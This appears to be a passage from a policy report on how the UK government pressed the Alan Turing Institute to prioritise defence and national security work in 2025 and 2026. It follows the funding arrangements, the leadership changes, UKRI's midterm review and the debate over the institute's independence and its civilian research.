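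The core grant is not defence money, but some of it may pay for defence research. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* lists defence and security among the areas the grant should help, along with health and the environment. In 2024–25 the institute also moved £5 million from its general funds into new programmes in these three areas, but did not publish how much went to each. The institute may therefore spend more on defence than it receives in defence income.

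The award followed a five-year review managed by EPSRC (2024). The review panel had made further funding conditional on the governance changes. Under the old constitution, each founding university appointed its own trustee. Since February 2024, each has only been able to propose candidates, and the board makes the final choice. There must be at least as many independent trustees as trustees from the founding members, and the independent chair has the casting vote. The MoD and Dstl gained no seat, although defence work was by then bringing in almost a quarter of the institute's income.

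EPSRC also required a review midway through the grant, and UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* has since called for better value for money. The trustees wrote in their 2023–24 report that the award "significantly mitigated" the risk to the institute's long-term funding, but the government put the grant in doubt in 2025.

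## The government's demand for more defence work, 2025 and 2026

### Peter Kyle's letter

The Turing was already cutting its research when the government intervened. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in its leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The cuts were part of a strategy called Turing 2.0, which covered defence, health and the environment.

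In early July, Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the Turing to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (technology that the UK itself controls) first. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support this. He also wanted executives with a relevant background and knowledge of the sector, which fairly clearly implied that some of the current ones should be replaced.

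Kyle promised that defence and national security funders would maintain their current research spending at the institute for three years. They would also place more of their own staff there and supply new research problems, according to Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. The institute would keep the funding it needed for its reforms, but the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026, and further investment would depend on the institute delivering what Kyle had asked for. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. The quoted passages are milder, but even a possible review was serious because the core grant made up more than a third of the institute's income.

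Kyle was therefore asking for much more defence work without offering more defence money. The defence partnership brought in less than a third of the institute's income. If that income stayed level, the Turing could make defence its main work only by spending its core grant on defence or letting its other work shrink. Using the core grant would shift part of the cost of defence research onto the civilian science budget.

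The timing probably mattered, because the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just committed the UK to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that could go on security in a broad sense. When asked whether the Turing's funding would count, Downing Street replied that the 1.5% would include investments in "the overall resilience of our society", which left room to count it.

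### The institute's reply

Kyle acknowledged that the Turing was independent. A charity's trustees are legally responsible for its decisions, so he could pressure the board but not give it orders.

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, published their answer on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, as Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports. They also said they would continue environment and healthcare work where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Kyle had asked for a little more, since he wanted the other work to serve defence too.

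The institute had by then set up a working group of government officials and its own senior staff. The Stack reported that the group had chosen its first areas of focus and would meet regularly. The institute also promised closer relations with the defence and security agencies "at executive and board level".

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. She said the restructuring was nearly finished and it was the right time for new leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift* reports that her successor's tasks would include working more closely with defence partners, agreeing specific research with them and bringing in more defence expertise.

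Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a Cabinet reshuffle that month, but the government kept his policy. On 18 September the minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the government was still working with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

### The October programme and the infrastructure mission

At the end of October the Turing launched a new research programme and said it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Computer Weekly attributed these cuts to Kyle's letter, but Girolami had already announced in April that 82 projects would not continue, so most of the cuts would probably have happened without the letter. The letter may still have affected which projects survived.

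The programme kept three areas: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. The main new defence project was a "mission" to build AI tools that protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy, transport and utilities, from cyberattacks. The institute also planned more work with defence and security partners on AI security, "protective sensing" and the assessment of strategic threats, according to Horton's *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (2025).

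The institute did not describe the mission's methods in the announcement. One common approach is to train a program on the normal traffic in a control network, such as the one that opens and closes valves at a waterworks, and have it flag anything unusual. This suits control networks fairly well because machines tend to send the same few kinds of message on a regular schedule. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a network carries a million messages a day and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand, engineers get 1,000 false alarms a day, and most days contain no attack. Engineers also cannot simply disconnect a suspicious machine if it is running a power station.

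Companies and public bodies other than the MoD run most of this infrastructure, and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre is the part of government that advises them on cyberattacks, so the MoD is not the obvious first customer for such tools. The armed forces would benefit too, since their bases use the same electricity and water, but the mission fits GCHQ's work better than Dstl's.

### Blythe Crawford's advice

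The board also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had recently commanded the Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise on how the institute could support the government's plans for AI in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November 2025, after the launch of the programme they might have been expected to shape.

The institute does not appear to have published them. Crawford was still an adviser in January 2026, when he spoke at an event on protecting infrastructure. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Resilience of the UK's National Infrastructure* (2026) also lists a job for him at Tiberius Aerospace, a defence company. That is a good reason to publish the advice, so that readers can judge whether any of it favoured the defence industry.

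### The Charity Commission case

In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They alleged that the institute's leaders had misused public money, presided over a toxic culture and failed to fulfil its purpose. They also warned that the institute was in danger of collapse. Gurr told the BBC in October that a third party had investigated every concern and found "no substance" in any of them. By then three directors and the chief technology officer had also left.

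According to the recruitment site AcademicJobs, the commission closed its case in March 2026 by giving the trustees regulatory advice, and said it would keep monitoring the institute's governance. This was a fairly mild outcome, since the commission can also issue official warnings or open statutory inquiries. The advice and continued monitoring suggest that the commission was not wholly satisfied, though they do not prove the staff's allegations.

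Gurr, who had received Kyle's letter as chair, resigned on 1 April. Kyle and the chief executive who helped answer the letter also left their posts within nine months of it.

### UKRI's review of April 2026

UKRI published the results of its midterm review the same month. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It made five main recommendations:

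- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger and more transparent governance and choice of priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with key stakeholders, including representation on the board
- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC

In its first recommendation, the panel went further than the October programme and called for a single mission, only six months after the institute had chosen three areas of work. Some environmental research could fit that mission, since better storm forecasts help a country prepare for floods. The health mission, which uses computer models of individual patients' hearts to improve treatment, is harder to fit.

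The third recommendation, "reinstating" external advice, is important for defence research because outside scientists cannot read classified results, so someone with clearance has to check them. The word "reinstating" suggests that the institute had let this advice lapse. If so, it was taking on more secret work with fewer people to question its quality.

UKRI asked the institute to produce a plan and measures of success by September 2026, with an independent assessment to follow.

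### George Williamson and "national resilience"

The new chief executive, George Williamson, came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which designs equipment for the intelligence agencies. He had the experience of secret work that Kyle wanted in the leadership, though more in intelligence than in the armed forces.

In October 2026 Williamson told the Guardian that the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation by foreign states. He also wanted the UK to have some AI that it could use without anyone's permission. In June the United States had temporarily blocked foreign access to the best models from the American company Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Williamson accepted that the Turing could not match the budgets of the big AI companies and suggested building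 smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

This agenda overlaps heavily with Kyle's. Both men wanted sovereign AI and more work on security, and the infrastructure mission fits either agenda. But Kyle listed defence first, and resilience is a broader idea that can include hospitals, power cuts and false stories on social media. Some projects fit one label much better than the other, such as helping a commander plan an attack (defence) or keeping the trains running during a cyberattack (resilience).

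The broader word could help the institute, because it may be more acceptable to academics who dislike military work and it gives some civilian research a reason to continue. It could be less useful to the MoD, which would have to compete for researchers' time with every department with something to protect. UKRI's wording of the mission includes both ideas, so it does not settle how much of the work should be military.

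### The new government and the November review

The demand has now outlasted a prime minister as well as a science secretary. Andy Burnham was leading the government by November 2026, according to Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026). Responsibility for science had moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where McDonald (2026) was writing as science minister by September. A letter in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan had become minister for AI and attended Cabinet.

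There is no public sign that the new ministers have withdrawn or softened Kyle's demand. Williamson gave his interview after they were appointed and described a direction very close to the one UKRI's panel had recommended. But the ministers may care less about the subject than Kyle did and have left UKRI to carry on.

On 30 November a review found the Turing was making "positive progress" towards better value for money and was on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The newspaper calls it a midterm review, but it was probably the independent assessment UKRI had promised for the autumn. "Positive progress" is a weaker verdict than "satisfactory". The finding suggests the institute is in less immediate danger of losing its core grant, but it is little evidence of whether the institute's defence research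 has improved.

### What changed for Dstl and the MoD

The most visible change for the MoD is a new research centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), which the institute set up in April 2026. AIDA studies how the armed forces can use AI responsibly and effectively, and produces public reports, workshops and advice for senior officials, according to an advertisement for its deputy lead (The Alan Turing Institute, 2026). The institute wanted someone whose research had informed policy at the MoD, the Defence AI Centre, the armed forces' main commands or NATO. The post is therefore closer to a think-tank job than to the technical research that Dstl planned for DARe.

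The successful candidate would also help to improve AIDA's "financial sustainability" and would need a record of winning research grants. This suggests that the centre has to find at least some of its own money, and the advertisement does not mention a long-term MoD grant. Staff would mentor AIDA's researchers "in line with Defence's feedback and requirements". That is normal for contract research but a little uncomfortable for a centre that may need to tell the MoD that one of its AI projects is irresponsible.

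The institute was also expanding a team that builds software and AI models for its national security partners. In September 2026 it advertised four defence and national security posts in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, which suggests that this growth mainly serves GCHQ. For one post, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) required candidates to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance, and to pass a check by the government partners. By contrast, Dstl had expected in 2022 that most staff at its two AI hubs would not need clearance for their daily work.

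DARe was still part of the institute's defence work in October 2025, seven months after Dstl's initial three years of funding ended. Dstl has probably extended the funding in some form, but neither side seems to have announced a new agreement or a sum. The defence programme then also included the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which studies policy, and the institute's separate centre for cyber defence.

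There is no public record of a board seat for the MoD or Dstl either. In April 2026, eight months after the institute had promised closer ties at board level, UKRI's panel was still recommending board representation for stakeholders. Its published recommendations did not name them. The defence funders promised only level spending, so the clearest gains for Dstl and the MoD so far are a regular working group, a policy research centre and a chief executive who knows the field.

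### The case for focus and the loss of civilian research

The government argued mainly that the institute did too many things. Vallance said it had to move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model". The institute agreed that it should do only research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do.

Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, objected that a narrow focus would exclude many researchers, and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI. A member of staff who had consulted colleagues similarly argued in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that AI is valuable because it applies to so many fields, and that a national institute should work across them.

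The Turing was too small to do 104 projects well. That is a strong argument for doing fewer projects, but not for choosing defence, since the institute could have concentrated on health instead. The better argument for defence is that the Turing has security-cleared staff and years of access to the agencies' problems, which universities mostly lack. The government gave this argument surprisingly little emphasis.

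Ministers also avoided promising to protect other research. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd was asked how the government would stop the new cyber-defence programme from affecting funding for non-defence AI. She replied that health and the environment remained two of the institute's three "grand challenges", but did not guarantee funding (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Research on AI and society looked even more exposed, because the institute's leaders reportedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy.

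### Independence

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to making defence research almost the institute's only work, though not to defence research as such. He called the change "a perversion" of the institute's original mission and thought the government was using it to deal with a management problem. He also wanted the Turing to give ministers dispassionate advice on ethics and regulation.

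The science department replied that the institute relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input". That is reasonable, but Kyle went further than that by asking for a new purpose and new leaders and tying future investment to the result. The core grant and the defence partnership together supplied about two-thirds of the institute's income in 2024–25. Its researchers can still criticise government policy on military AI, but doing so means criticising the institute's main funders.

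### A separate institute, or a new one

Another option was to create a separate institute for defence AI and keep the Turing general. Academics who object to military work could then have stayed at the Turing, and the new institute could have had secure buildings and vetted staff from the start. The main arguments against it are cost and delay. The UK already has Dstl for secret research, and a new institute would have to recruit from the same small pool of people who are good at AI and can get clearance. It might also lack the contact with university researchers who do not normally work on defence, which is what Dstl originally wanted from the Turing.

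Two weeks after the news of Kyle's letter, UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported a more drastic demand from the Centre for British Progress. The think tank said the institute needed a complete overhaul of its leadership and governance to play a credible part in national security. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) agreed that the institute's problems began well before Kyle, and complained that it had failed to prepare the government for major developments in AI.

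UKRI's panel took these problems seriously but did not recommend closure, because it thought the people, partnerships and science were worth keeping. Rebuilding from nothing would also have interrupted the defence partnership, the part of the institute the government most wanted to keep. The think tank got part of what it asked for, since the chair and chief executive have both left. Whether the institute needs further change depends mostly on how good its recent defence research is, and outsiders can see very little of that research.
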